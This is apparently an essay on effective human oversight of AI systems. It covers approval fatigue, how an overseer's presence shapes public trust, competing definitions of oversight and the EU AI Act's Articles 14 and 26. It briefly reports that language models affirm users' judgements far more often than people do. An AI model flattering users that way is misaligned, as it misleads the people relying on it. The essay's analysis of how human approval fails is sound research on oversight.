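Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to supervise it while pursuing her own goal, and it produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which she stops paying close attention to what she approves. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and users' own reports, and they did not measure any decline themselves.

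*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) provides more direct evidence of approval fatigue. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its programming agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. They caught the command 13.6 per cent of the time, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A caseworker who approved every step of 50-step claims would reach that point by the end of her first one.

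The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

In ordinary use, users approved 97 per cent of the agent's requests. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect overseer would approve 99 per cent of steps if 99 per cent were right. But users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. They may find it easier to judge whether a plan is what they want than whether a command is safe, though they may have rejected some plans only because they had changed their minds.

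People can also miss problems that they are able to judge. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 300 people in the United States each wrote a message, such as a reply to their mother's question about work, and then compared it with an agent's draft. The researchers had chosen drafts that revealed sensitive information, such as confidential details about the person's employer in the reply to the mother. Even so, 48.0 per cent of participants preferred the agent's draft or thought both were good.

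The researchers judged harm by participants' own later ratings of each disclosure. Harmful disclosure rose from 15.7 per cent in the drafts participants wrote themselves to 55.0 per cent once they could choose the agent's draft. The second figure is 38.4 per cent if "both are good" does not count as accepting the agent's draft. Many participants had based their choice on tone or wording.

Participants chose before the survey mentioned privacy, so their choices show what people overlook when nobody tells them what to look for. The models that wrote the drafts are now old, and newer ones may disclose less. A caseworker reviewing an agent's letter to an employer could still approve it for its polite tone and miss that it mentions the applicant's illness.

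### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

People change how they oversee an agent as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the programming agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

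Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It argues that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Mitchell and colleagues are less optimistic that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, arguing that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out.

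The figures show that experienced users still watch the agent, but not that they catch more errors. Only 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate is also measured per turn, and an agent that does not have to wait for approval may do more in each turn. If each turn contained three times as many actions, a rise from 5 to 9 per cent would mean fewer interruptions per action. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

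Giving up approvals may do little harm where they catch as few errors as they did among Anthropic's testers. It is riskier for actions that nobody can undo, because an interruption may come too late. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions it studied across its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the caseworker would have to approve about 400 of the 50,000 steps and could monitor the rest. But nearly half of the actions studied were in software engineering, and an agent that sends letters and makes payments would probably need more approvals.

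Monitoring also requires someone who can recognise a mistake while the agent is working. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review, and that people may change their habits more slowly, or differently, where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it. Among its customers' agents, people had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the classification sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. An experienced programmer may interrupt an agent when she sees it editing the wrong file. The caseworker could stop an agent that was writing to the wrong hospital, but she would not notice it misreading a scan, so the office would need a doctor to check some of the readings.

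## How an overseer's presence changes the public's trust

People who apply for a benefit cannot test the AI system that decides their claims, and few will ever see how a caseworker oversees it. They may still trust the system more if they learn, perhaps from a line in the decision letter, that a person oversees it.

### Does a human in the loop reassure people?

Naomi Aoki, who studies public management, tested this in an online experiment published in 2021. Her hypothesis was that when people hear that a public service uses AI, their trust in it depends on whether they are also assured that humans are still involved (University of Tokyo, 2020). Laux cites her finding that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is in the loop. This finding concerns people's first reaction to an announcement, so it does not show how long the reassurance would last after a wrongful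 refusal.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, describes a German experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020) with similar results. Participants considered AI in public administration less legitimate than human decision-makers, but more legitimate when it supported officials than when it replaced them. They consistently saw decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. Legitimacy differs from trust, however. An applicant may believe that a system is accurate and still think that only an official has the right to refuse her.

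Whether an overseer raises trust also depends on what people compare her with. *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Creating Clinical Research Documents* (2026) reports a survey about documents that explain clinical trials to patients, in which trust was lowest when AI worked without humans and highest when humans worked without AI. If the same pattern holds for welfare offices, one that adds a caseworker to a fully automated system should gain trust, but one where caseworkers used to decide every claim may lose some if they now oversee AI instead.

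Surveys that only compare trust in people with trust in machines cannot show how an overseer's presence changes trust in AI. In *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* (2025), 56.7 per cent of respondents trusted a doctor more than AI to suggest treatment. The paper calls this a clear preference for human oversight, but respondents were comparing AI with a doctor who decides alone, not with a doctor who oversees AI.

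*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) looks at what people think is missing when no human is involved. In June 2025, 488 people in Germany read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each ask an AI tool for legal advice, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Respondents then described the risks in their own words. They mentioned AI errors most often for both the advice and the mediation. The lack of a human element, such as empathy, came third for the advice and second for the mediation. Some would accept the technology if lawyers were in the background or a person checked its advice first, while others hoped an AI would be harder to corrupt than a judge.

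Yet respondents were about as willing to accept AI mediation, which left out the judge, as AI advice. When asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks, they gave mediation an average of 3.28 out of 5 and advice 3.29. The two tasks differ in other ways, and nobody read a version of the mediation with a judge, so the survey cannot show how much difference a judge would make.

Respondents who thought AI systems were fair were more willing to accept the risks, whereas their opinion of the German legal system made no measurable difference. This is some evidence against the view in *The Sanction of Authority* that the public trusts or distrusts the institution around AI. But the story was about a fictional tool, and respondents may not have thought about who would regulate it.

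### The two hospitals

The In-Mind article on human oversight describes two hypothetical understaffed hospitals that use an AI tool called DocBot to write treatment plans. AutoMedica uses the plans as they are, while doctors at BetterTogether review them and can change them. Most patients would probably trust BetterTogether more, but they would not know how well its doctors review the plans.

The article supposes that DocBot's diagnoses are right 90 per cent of the time and the doctors' 80 per cent, the same figures as for the benefits office's system and caseworker. AutoMedica diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients correctly. BetterTogether also gets 900 right if its doctors approve everything, but 912 if they do as well as the trusting caseworker and 870 if they do as badly as the suspicious one. A notice that a doctor reviews every plan is true in all three cases.

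Such a notice also leaves out whether the doctor forms her judgment before or after she sees DocBot's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) argues from its experiments that this order can greatly affect decisions.

People trust an AI system more when a human overseer is present, but her presence does not show that she catches errors. Adding an overseer can therefore raise trust without making the system more trustworthy. Laux warns that such trust may harm people's interests. A patient who would have sought a second opinion on DocBot's plan might not once a doctor has signed it.

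Aoki's experiment supports the claim about trust. Experiments on over-reliance support the claim about errors, as does Ben Green's 2022 survey of oversight policies. According to Laux, Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do the overseeing assigned to them. The argument shows that trust can rise in this way, but not how often it does.

Trust that the doctors have not earned is not always too high. Suppose DocBot is right 90 per cent of the time and the doctors approve everything. Patients would think it was right 70 per cent of the time if it worked alone, and 90 per cent of the time once a doctor signs its plans. The second belief is correct, but it is unwarranted on Jacovi and colleagues' causal definition, because the signature would reassure patients just as much if DocBot were worse. Even so, the signature might stop them from refusing good treatment. It does more harm when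 it leads patients who would otherwise judge DocBot correctly to think it almost never fails.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured people's willingness to use an algorithm and the accuracy of the results. Their 292 participants in Switzerland, many of them students, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. They could choose estimates from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimates unchanged, while the other could adjust them.

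Participants who could not adjust the estimates chose the model 66 per cent of the time. Those who could adjust them chose it 7 percentage points more often. They were also more confident in their predictions, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones.

These participants could correct the algorithm themselves, so the experiment shows that people are more willing to use an algorithm they can correct, even when they correct it badly. An applicant who is told that a caseworker can correct the algorithm may react differently.

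### What else a person might add

A caseworker who catches no errors in her first review might still improve the service by explaining decisions, listening to objections and answering for the result. According to In-Mind, people respond well to human involvement partly because they expect such benefits. They also tend to think that a human will show more empathy, consider their circumstances and be easier to persuade. Valuing these things does not mean that an applicant misjudges accuracy, but she is mistaken if she expects them from a caseworker who cannot provide them.

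The caseworker can explain a refusal only if she knows the reason. If the system shows her that it counted the applicant's lodger as a partner, she can tell the applicant, who can produce the rental agreement. If it shows only the word "refuse", she may look through the file and offer a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, and the applicant might spend weeks collecting evidence on the wrong point. In-Mind makes a similar point about DocBot, whose results may be as opaque to the doctor as to the patients who expect her to explain them.

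An applicant has a real chance to contest a refusal if a good objection would change it, which requires a caseworker with the authority to reverse the decision and enough time to consider new evidence. Suppose she approves all 1,000 decisions at first, including 100 errors, 50 of which are wrongful refusals. If 20 of the wrongly refused applicants complain and she corrects 15 of those decisions, the number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 915. A study of only her first review would not count these corrections.

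The other 30 people who were wrongly refused get nothing, because they never complained. Some may have stayed silent because the letter said an official had checked the decision. If so, the reassurance would weaken the complaints process that was supposed to justify it. None of these studies measured this effect, but an office could test for it by mentioning the caseworker in only some applicants' letters and comparing appeal rates between the two groups.

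Some reassurance has no such basis. In-Mind compares a purely symbolic human role to the picture of a credit card that appears when someone pays with a phone. The picture makes the payment feel familiar but doesn't help process it. People may need this kind of comfort less as they get used to AI, so the effect that Aoki found could shrink.

### The overseer who takes the blame

The presence of a caseworker also suggests that someone will answer for mistakes. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how this can go wrong in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame when a system she had little control over fails, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

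One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Much of the blame fell on the operators responsible for the plant, but they could not see its condition. A light on their control panel had led them to think that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

The caseworker could end up in the same position. If she has to sign 1,000 decisions in a 40-hour week, she has 2.4 minutes for each. When a wrongful refusal leaves a family without income, the agency can point to her signature and discipline her. The family then has someone to blame, but the agency still allows 2.4 minutes per file and the vendor's system still makes the same mistake. The public may trust the agency more after it punishes her, even though the next family is no safer.

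Elish's case histories show how an operator can come to be blamed, but not how often operators are blamed unfairly. Some overseers deserve blame. If the caseworker had half an hour, a payslip that plainly contradicted the refusal and the authority to override it, she should be held responsible for letting it stand. If she had 2.4 minutes and no payslip, the people who designed her job should bear more of the responsibility for the result than she does.

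### When acceptable risk counts as trustworthiness

Regulators can also encourage people to trust a system for the wrong reasons. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The proposal banned practices with unacceptable risks. It allowed high-risk systems on the market if their remaining risks were acceptable, and required an assessment before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". Developers could assess many of these systems themselves, although they stood to profit from a favourable result.

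Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on who bears it. Suppose the vendor of a benefits system considers 100 errors in 1,000 decisions too many, but expects a caseworker to catch 60 of them. It judges the remaining 40 acceptable. The applicants had no say in that judgement, and they cannot take their claims to another welfare office. If the caseworker catches only 30 errors, 70 remain, and her presence has made the system look safer than it is.

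Laux and colleagues also think institutions have to establish and maintain trustworthiness through continuing controls, communication and accountability. They object to the idea that a system is either trustworthy or not on the day it goes on sale. People who have faced discrimination may reasonably distrust a certificate that satisfies other people.

It is also unclear whether a legal standard for acceptable risk would produce trust. Researchers have found that people who trust institutions tend to find technological risks more acceptable, but either could cause the other. If trust in regulators makes risks seem acceptable, the AI Act will reassure only people who already trust it. If instead people trust a technology because they find its risks acceptable, their own view of its results will matter more than the developer's.

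Part of this criticism is about wording. A regulator has to decide which systems may be sold, and acceptable risk is a reasonable test for that. In-Mind notes that the Act also requires monitoring throughout a system's life, so the pre-sale assessment is not the only safeguard. But an applicant would probably find "its developer judged the remaining risk acceptable" less reassuring than "trustworthy", even when both describe the same assessment.

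More honest information might lower trust. Laux and colleagues mention a British requirement for annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories. The reports were meant to make research more trustworthy through openness, but they seem only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and the pharmaceutical industry. A welfare agency that published how many errors its caseworkers miss might lose trust in the same way, even though applicants would then have better grounds for whatever trust they kept. An agency that measured its success by public trust would therefore have a reason to mention its caseworkers in every letter without publishing how many errors they miss.

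## Competing definitions of effective oversight

Researchers have defined effective oversight by its results, by whether overseers are able to do the job, by whether anyone is really in control of the system, and by what overseers are there for. An agency that counts the errors its caseworkers miss is using the first kind of definition. These definitions lead to different judgments of the four caseworkers below, who each oversee 1,000 decisions.

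| Caseworker | What she does | Right decisions without her | Right decisions with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Reads every file, finds no errors because the system made none, and overrides nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lucky | Reads nothing and overrides three outputs at random, all of which happen to be wrong | 900 | 903 |
| Suspicious | Catches 60 of the 100 errors but overturns 90 right outputs | 900 | 870 |
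| Inattentive | Has the skill, time and authority to catch errors, but no longer opens the files | 900 | 900 |

The careful caseworker oversees a better system than the other three do. The lucky caseworker's result is unusual, because three random overrides would all fall on wrong outputs only about once in 1,000 attempts.

### What the overseer is able to do

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk, and work out what a person needs in order to achieve it reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

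- *Causal power* is the power to make enough of a difference to the system or its effects. Someone with a stop button that doesn't work has only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide, including what the risk is and what would reduce it. She doesn't need to know everything.
- *Self-control* is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Someone severely short of sleep may lack it, and so may someone whose job is so dull that no normal person could concentrate on it.
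- *Fitting intentions* are intentions that suit the role. She has to want to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

On their account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk, which gives the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Their example of someone who is responsible but not effective is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. He lacks fitting intentions, but he is to blame because he has the power, knowledge and self-control to do the job well.

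The formula also explains why it would be unfair to blame the caseworker who has 2.4 minutes for each file and never sees the payslip that contradicts a refusal. Because she lacks epistemic access, she cannot oversee the decision effectively and is not morally responsible for the error.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and call an overseer effective if she is effective enough for her setting. They do not try to settle how much is enough. A 2026 legal chapter by Melanie Fink, summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), takes a similar approach, organising the AI Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, her understanding of the system and her working environment. Sterz and colleagues say the environment helps or hinders the four conditions. For example, an overseer who has to write a report after every override may let an output stand because she can't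 think of a good explanation for rejecting it.

By this definition, the careful caseworker is effective because she would have noticed an error and could have corrected it. Similarly, a lifeguard has done her job even on a day when nobody needs rescuing. The lucky caseworker is ineffective because she knew nothing about the three files she overrode.

The inattentive caseworker is harder to classify. If epistemic access means knowing enough, she lacks it because she has not opened the files. But then the formula implies that she isn't morally responsible for the errors she misses, even though she misses them because she didn't look. If epistemic access means only being able to find out, she has it and remains responsible, and her failure must lie in her intentions or her self-control. She is ineffective on either reading, but the agency needs to know which is right, because putting better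 information on her screen won't help if she has stopped looking at it.

Under Sterz and colleagues' definition, too much trust can make an overseer ineffective even before she misses an error. In their account, an overseer who stops checking a reliable system loses epistemic access, and learned carelessness is either a problem of self-control or a sign that her intentions no longer fit the role.

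Sterz and colleagues' definition can't be applied to the suspicious caseworker without first deciding which results matter. She can act, means well and reads the files, so whether her oversight is effective depends on whether she knows enough. Under the definition, she knows enough if she can achieve the relevant objectives. If the objective is to have fewer wrong decisions, she doesn't, because the number of correct decisions falls to 870. If it is to prevent wrongful refusals, almost regardless of other consequences, perhaps she does.

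### What the oversight achieves

The most direct way to include results in a definition is to call oversight effective if the person and the system together do less harm than the system alone. Gaube and colleagues propose a definition of this kind, judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

If we judge oversight only by the number of wrong decisions, the lucky caseworker is effective, the suspicious one does harm, and the careful and inattentive ones are both ineffective because they make no difference. This is a poor measure because it rewards carelessness that happened to turn out well and does not distinguish someone who reads every file from someone who reads none.

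A better version of the test uses expected harm, the average harm if the overseer worked the same way many times. Gaube and colleagues' use of the word "likelihood" suggests this reading. A random override makes a right output wrong nine times out of ten, so three random overrides reduce the number of right decisions by 2.4 on average. The lucky caseworker's method is therefore harmful, despite her result.

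The careful caseworker still contributes nothing if her system cannot fail, but she may contribute something if it could fail and hasn't yet. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the next update will introduce 100 errors per 1,000 decisions, and that she would catch 60 of them. Her presence then prevents an average of 0.6 errors per 1,000 decisions, as long as she doesn't overturn correct outputs. The inattentive caseworker would prevent none. Counting expected errors prevented therefore distinguishes the two, but it requires estimating what each would do in a situation that hasn't occurred, which is close to assessing their capacities.

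The suspicious caseworker corrects 60 errors and introduces 90, so she reduces total harm if missing an error is more than 1.5 times as bad as making a correct output wrong.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In *error detection*, she identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, she also leaves good outputs alone, so that she and the system can do better together than either would alone. The suspicious caseworker detects most errors but falls far short of synergy, so two agencies using this framework could disagree about whether her oversight is effective unless they specified which level they expected.

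Their framework also covers what an overseer needs, such as the right information and an intervention that is feasible at the time. These requirements build on the work of Sterz and colleagues, but here they are means of reducing harm, so a caseworker who met all of them without reducing harm would not be effective.

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down each person's duties revealed that it could become unclear which of two official overseers was responsible. This suggests that the template can help people find weaknesses in a plan, but it does not show that organisations using it reduce harm.

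Comparing oversight with the system alone also sets a very low standard when the system is very bad. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, which Michigan's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged people and sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they did not monitor. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its decisions were wrong. In cases that a person had reviewed, 44 per cent of the fraud allegations were wrong.

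The reviewers may have seen different kinds of cases, so the comparison does not prove that they caused the whole improvement. Even if they did, and so passed the test easily, 440 of every 1,000 accusations would still have been false. An outcome definition therefore needs a limit on acceptable harm as well as a comparison.

An outcome test judges oversight by its results, so trust matters only if it changes them. Two caseworkers who approve everything in the same set of cases get the same verdict, even if only one of them reads the files. This is practical because the agency doesn't need to know what its caseworkers are thinking, but it may discover over-trust only after someone has suffered from it.

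### Whether anyone is in control

Another concept, "meaningful human control", comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. They find that governments and scholars broadly support the idea but have no universally accepted definition of it, and that it remains too unclear to use directly in legislation.

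In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a philosophical account of such control. They observe that a person can be present, and even press a button, without being in control. One of their examples is an operator who presses the button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Acting quickly does not in itself rule out control. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when someone sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and instinctively hits the stop button, because she knows what is happening.

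The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person controls her actions only if her way of deciding responds to reasons and is her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these requirements into two conditions for systems that include both people and machines.

The *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, so that its behaviour would have been different if those facts or reasons had been. A system can produce good results without meeting this condition. In one example, a program learns to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and appears to do so perfectly. But it is detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

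The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. By the same reasoning, the inattentive caseworker cannot excuse herself by saying she did not know about the errors she missed, because she is responsible for having stopped opening the files.

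Under tracking, the careful caseworker adds control even though she overrides nothing. Suppose her system refuses everyone who applies on paper, and in this batch the paper applicants happen to be exactly the people who are not entitled. All 1,000 decisions are right, but for a bad reason. She reads the files and would overrule the system if an entitled person applied on paper, so the office as a whole responds to entitlement. The lucky caseworker adds no such control because she would have overridden the same three outputs even if they had been right.

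However, these conditions apply to the whole arrangement, not to one overseer. The person who satisfies the tracing condition could be a designer or a manager. The office could be under meaningful human control even with an inattentive caseworker, if the software followed the benefit rules closely enough and a manager understood its limits and accepted responsibility for it. That may be the right verdict on the office, but the agency can't use it to judge whether the caseworker is doing her job.

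Human control can also make decisions worse. The suspicious caseworker responds to what she reads and accepts responsibility for it, so she adds human control, but fewer decisions are right as a result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control doesn't guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it, which is why he is guilty. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of such control as avoiding "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible. A wrongly refused applicant would want someone to be responsible, but she would probably care more about getting the right decision.

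Over-trust can create such a gap even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think responsibility for its use lies with the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. In the benefits office, the vendor may know the system does badly on irregular incomes, while the caseworker knows she must answer for the decisions but thinks the system is almost always right.

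Besides better training, another remedy is to keep the system out of situations it can't handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot safely share the road with cyclists, and an office could send every file with irregular income straight to a person. But someone still has to decide whose reasons the system should track. The agency may want to save money, while the applicant wants someone to consider her circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people can accept the tracking condition and disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

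### What the overseer is there for

Crootof and colleagues argue that we can't tell whether adding a person to an AI system has worked unless we know what that person was supposed to do, which policymakers rarely specify. They identify nine roles, some of which they consider distasteful, and note that one person often has several.

| Role | Purpose | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
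| Corrective | To correct errors or bias, or to adapt decisions to unusual circumstances | She reverses a wrongful refusal |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it breaks down | She halts the system after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for decisions | She explains a refusal to the applicant |
| Dignitary | To protect the dignity of the people affected | She listens to the applicant before deciding |
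| Accountability | To have someone who is liable or can be blamed | She signs each decision |
| Stand-in | To serve as proof that something has been done, or to represent human values | Her name shows that a review took place |
| Friction | To slow decisions down | No refusal goes out until she has had it for a day |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a human job | The agency keeps her on the payroll |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | She helps applicants enter their details |

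The inattentive caseworker fails to correct errors but fully meets a definition of oversight that only requires a person to be present. The suspicious one may be good at slowing decisions down. The lucky one corrects three errors but could not justify any of the corrections to an applicant. The careful one has nothing to correct, but she can explain decisions and is ready to step in if the system fails.

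This flexibility is also the main weakness of judging oversight by role. An agency whose caseworkers catch no errors could claim afterwards that their purpose was to reassure applicants or to slow the process down. That claim would be harder to make if the agency had to name the role in advance. In-Mind likewise recommends deciding the purpose of oversight first, and criticises the AI Act for focusing almost entirely on reducing risk.

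Roles can conflict even when the agency names them. Holding every refusal for a day gives the caseworker time to correct it but delays an answer for everyone else. If she adapts many decisions to individual circumstances, applicants in similar situations may be treated differently.

A person may also have to fill one role without the means to fill another. Crootof and colleagues hold that someone can legitimately be accountable if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. These conditions closely resemble those Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility. Crootof and colleagues contrast such a person with the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The navigation system's display showed which station was steering the ship, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was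 the wrong station. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. The captain filled the accountability role, although the design had made it very hard for anyone on board to correct the mistake.

How trust matters depends on the caseworker's role. If she trusts the system too much, she will correct fewer errors, but she can still delay decisions or help applicants fill in forms. If her role is to justify decisions, it matters more whether applicants accept her reasons.

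### Whom she works with

All these definitions can be applied to a caseworker working alone. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. She builds on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interactions with others. If so, an overseer does not automatically keep her ability to judge a system when she changes workplaces.

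Suppose the system sometimes mistakes an applicant's lodger for her partner. A caseworker who sees this once may think it is a one-off error. If three caseworkers compare cases, they may recognise a pattern and tell the developers, who can correct the cause. Banks argues that this kind of cooperation is necessary because professionals working alone have repeatedly failed to prevent bias in decisions made with AI.

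Trust in the machine can weaken these relationships. Banks suggests that professionals may consult colleagues less often when a system gives them an impression of certainty. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements on average 49 per cent more often than people did, and users trusted and preferred the models that did so. She infers that people who rely on such systems may become less willing to accept criticism. The study concerned language models' agreement with their users, so it is only indirect evidence about a caseworker whose system approves and rejects claims.

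The four cases can't settle whether this account is right, because they don't describe anyone's colleagues. The careful caseworker might be losing her skill through isolation, and the inattentive one might start reading again if a colleague questioned his or her decisions. But good relationships could help produce effective oversight without defining it. Colleagues who get on well can overlook the same problems, and an agency would still need to find out whether caseworkers who talk to one another catch more errors.

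### The verdicts compared

The table applies the other definitions to the four caseworkers, taking the correction of errors as their role.

| Caseworker | Capacity | Actual results | Expected results | Does she add human control? | Corrective role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Effective | No difference | Effective only if the system might fail | Yes | Ready, but not needed |
| Lucky | Ineffective | Effective | Harmful | No | Succeeds three times by chance |
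| Suspicious | Effective only if she knows enough for the agency's objectives | Harmful, unless missed errors are more than 1.5 times as bad | The same | Yes | Catches 60 per cent of errors but creates more |
| Inattentive | Ineffective | No difference | No difference | No | Fails |

Some of the disagreement comes from assessing oversight at different times. Before an agency puts an AI system into use, it has no results to measure, so it can only check whether the caseworkers overseeing the system have the knowledge, authority and time they need. After a year, it would be odd to keep calling the caseworkers effective on those grounds if they had made the decisions worse. An agency can use both definitions by treating capacity as a reason to expect good results and then checking whether they appear.

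The suspicious caseworker would remain a problem until someone decided how to weigh her two kinds of mistake. Most of the definitions distinguish the careful caseworker from the inattentive one, but a log of overrides would be blank for both because neither ever overrides anything.

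## What the law requires of overseers

The AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, but it does not define "effectively". High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, so the rules would cover the system in the benefits office. The rules divide the duties between the provider (here, the vendor), which develops the system or has it developed and markets it, and the deployer (here, the welfare agency), which uses it under its own authority.

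### Article 14, clause by clause

Under Article 14(1), providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim, under Article 14(2), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. This aim differs from maximising the number of right decisions, and an agency could cite it as a reason to treat wrongful refusals as worse than wrongful payments, though the Act does not specify how much worse.

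Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(4) lists what overseers must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the overseer must be enabled to do | Possible example in the benefits office |
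|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The vendor reports that the system is right on only 60 per cent of files with irregular incomes |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on outputs automatically or too much | The screen reminds her of this before she confirms a refusal |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The system shows that it counted a lodger as a partner |
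| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can approve someone whom the system refused |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt | She can stop all decisions after a faulty update |

All five clauses concern what the overseer is able to do. A vendor could satisfy them all, and the inattentive caseworker could still sign 1,000 decisions without opening a file. Article 14 is therefore closest to the definition by Sterz and colleagues, who judge oversight by the overseer's capacities. Clauses (d) and (e) give her causal power, (a) and (c) give her knowledge, and (b) concerns her self-control. No clause covers their fourth condition, fitting intentions, perhaps because a vendor cannot build those into its software.

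In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) think the word "effectively" makes the duty more demanding. In their view, a provider that never finds out whether its measures work cannot claim to have made effective oversight possible. They therefore reject the argument that a provider has done enough once it has given overseers the means to be aware of automation bias, whether or not the overseers become aware of it. On their reading, a warning that every caseworker clicks away would not be enough.

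The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as images of their faces. The rest of Article 14 requires only that someone be able to check an output, but Article 14(5) bars a deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

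### What the agency must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties, and Article 26(2) requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A caseworker may lack the competence to judge brain scans, or the authority to override a system if every override needs a supervisor's signature.

The provision does not mention time. An applicant's lawyer could argue that a caseworker with 2.4 minutes per file lacks "necessary support". The agency could reply that Article 26(3) preserves its freedom to organise its own resources when it implements the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

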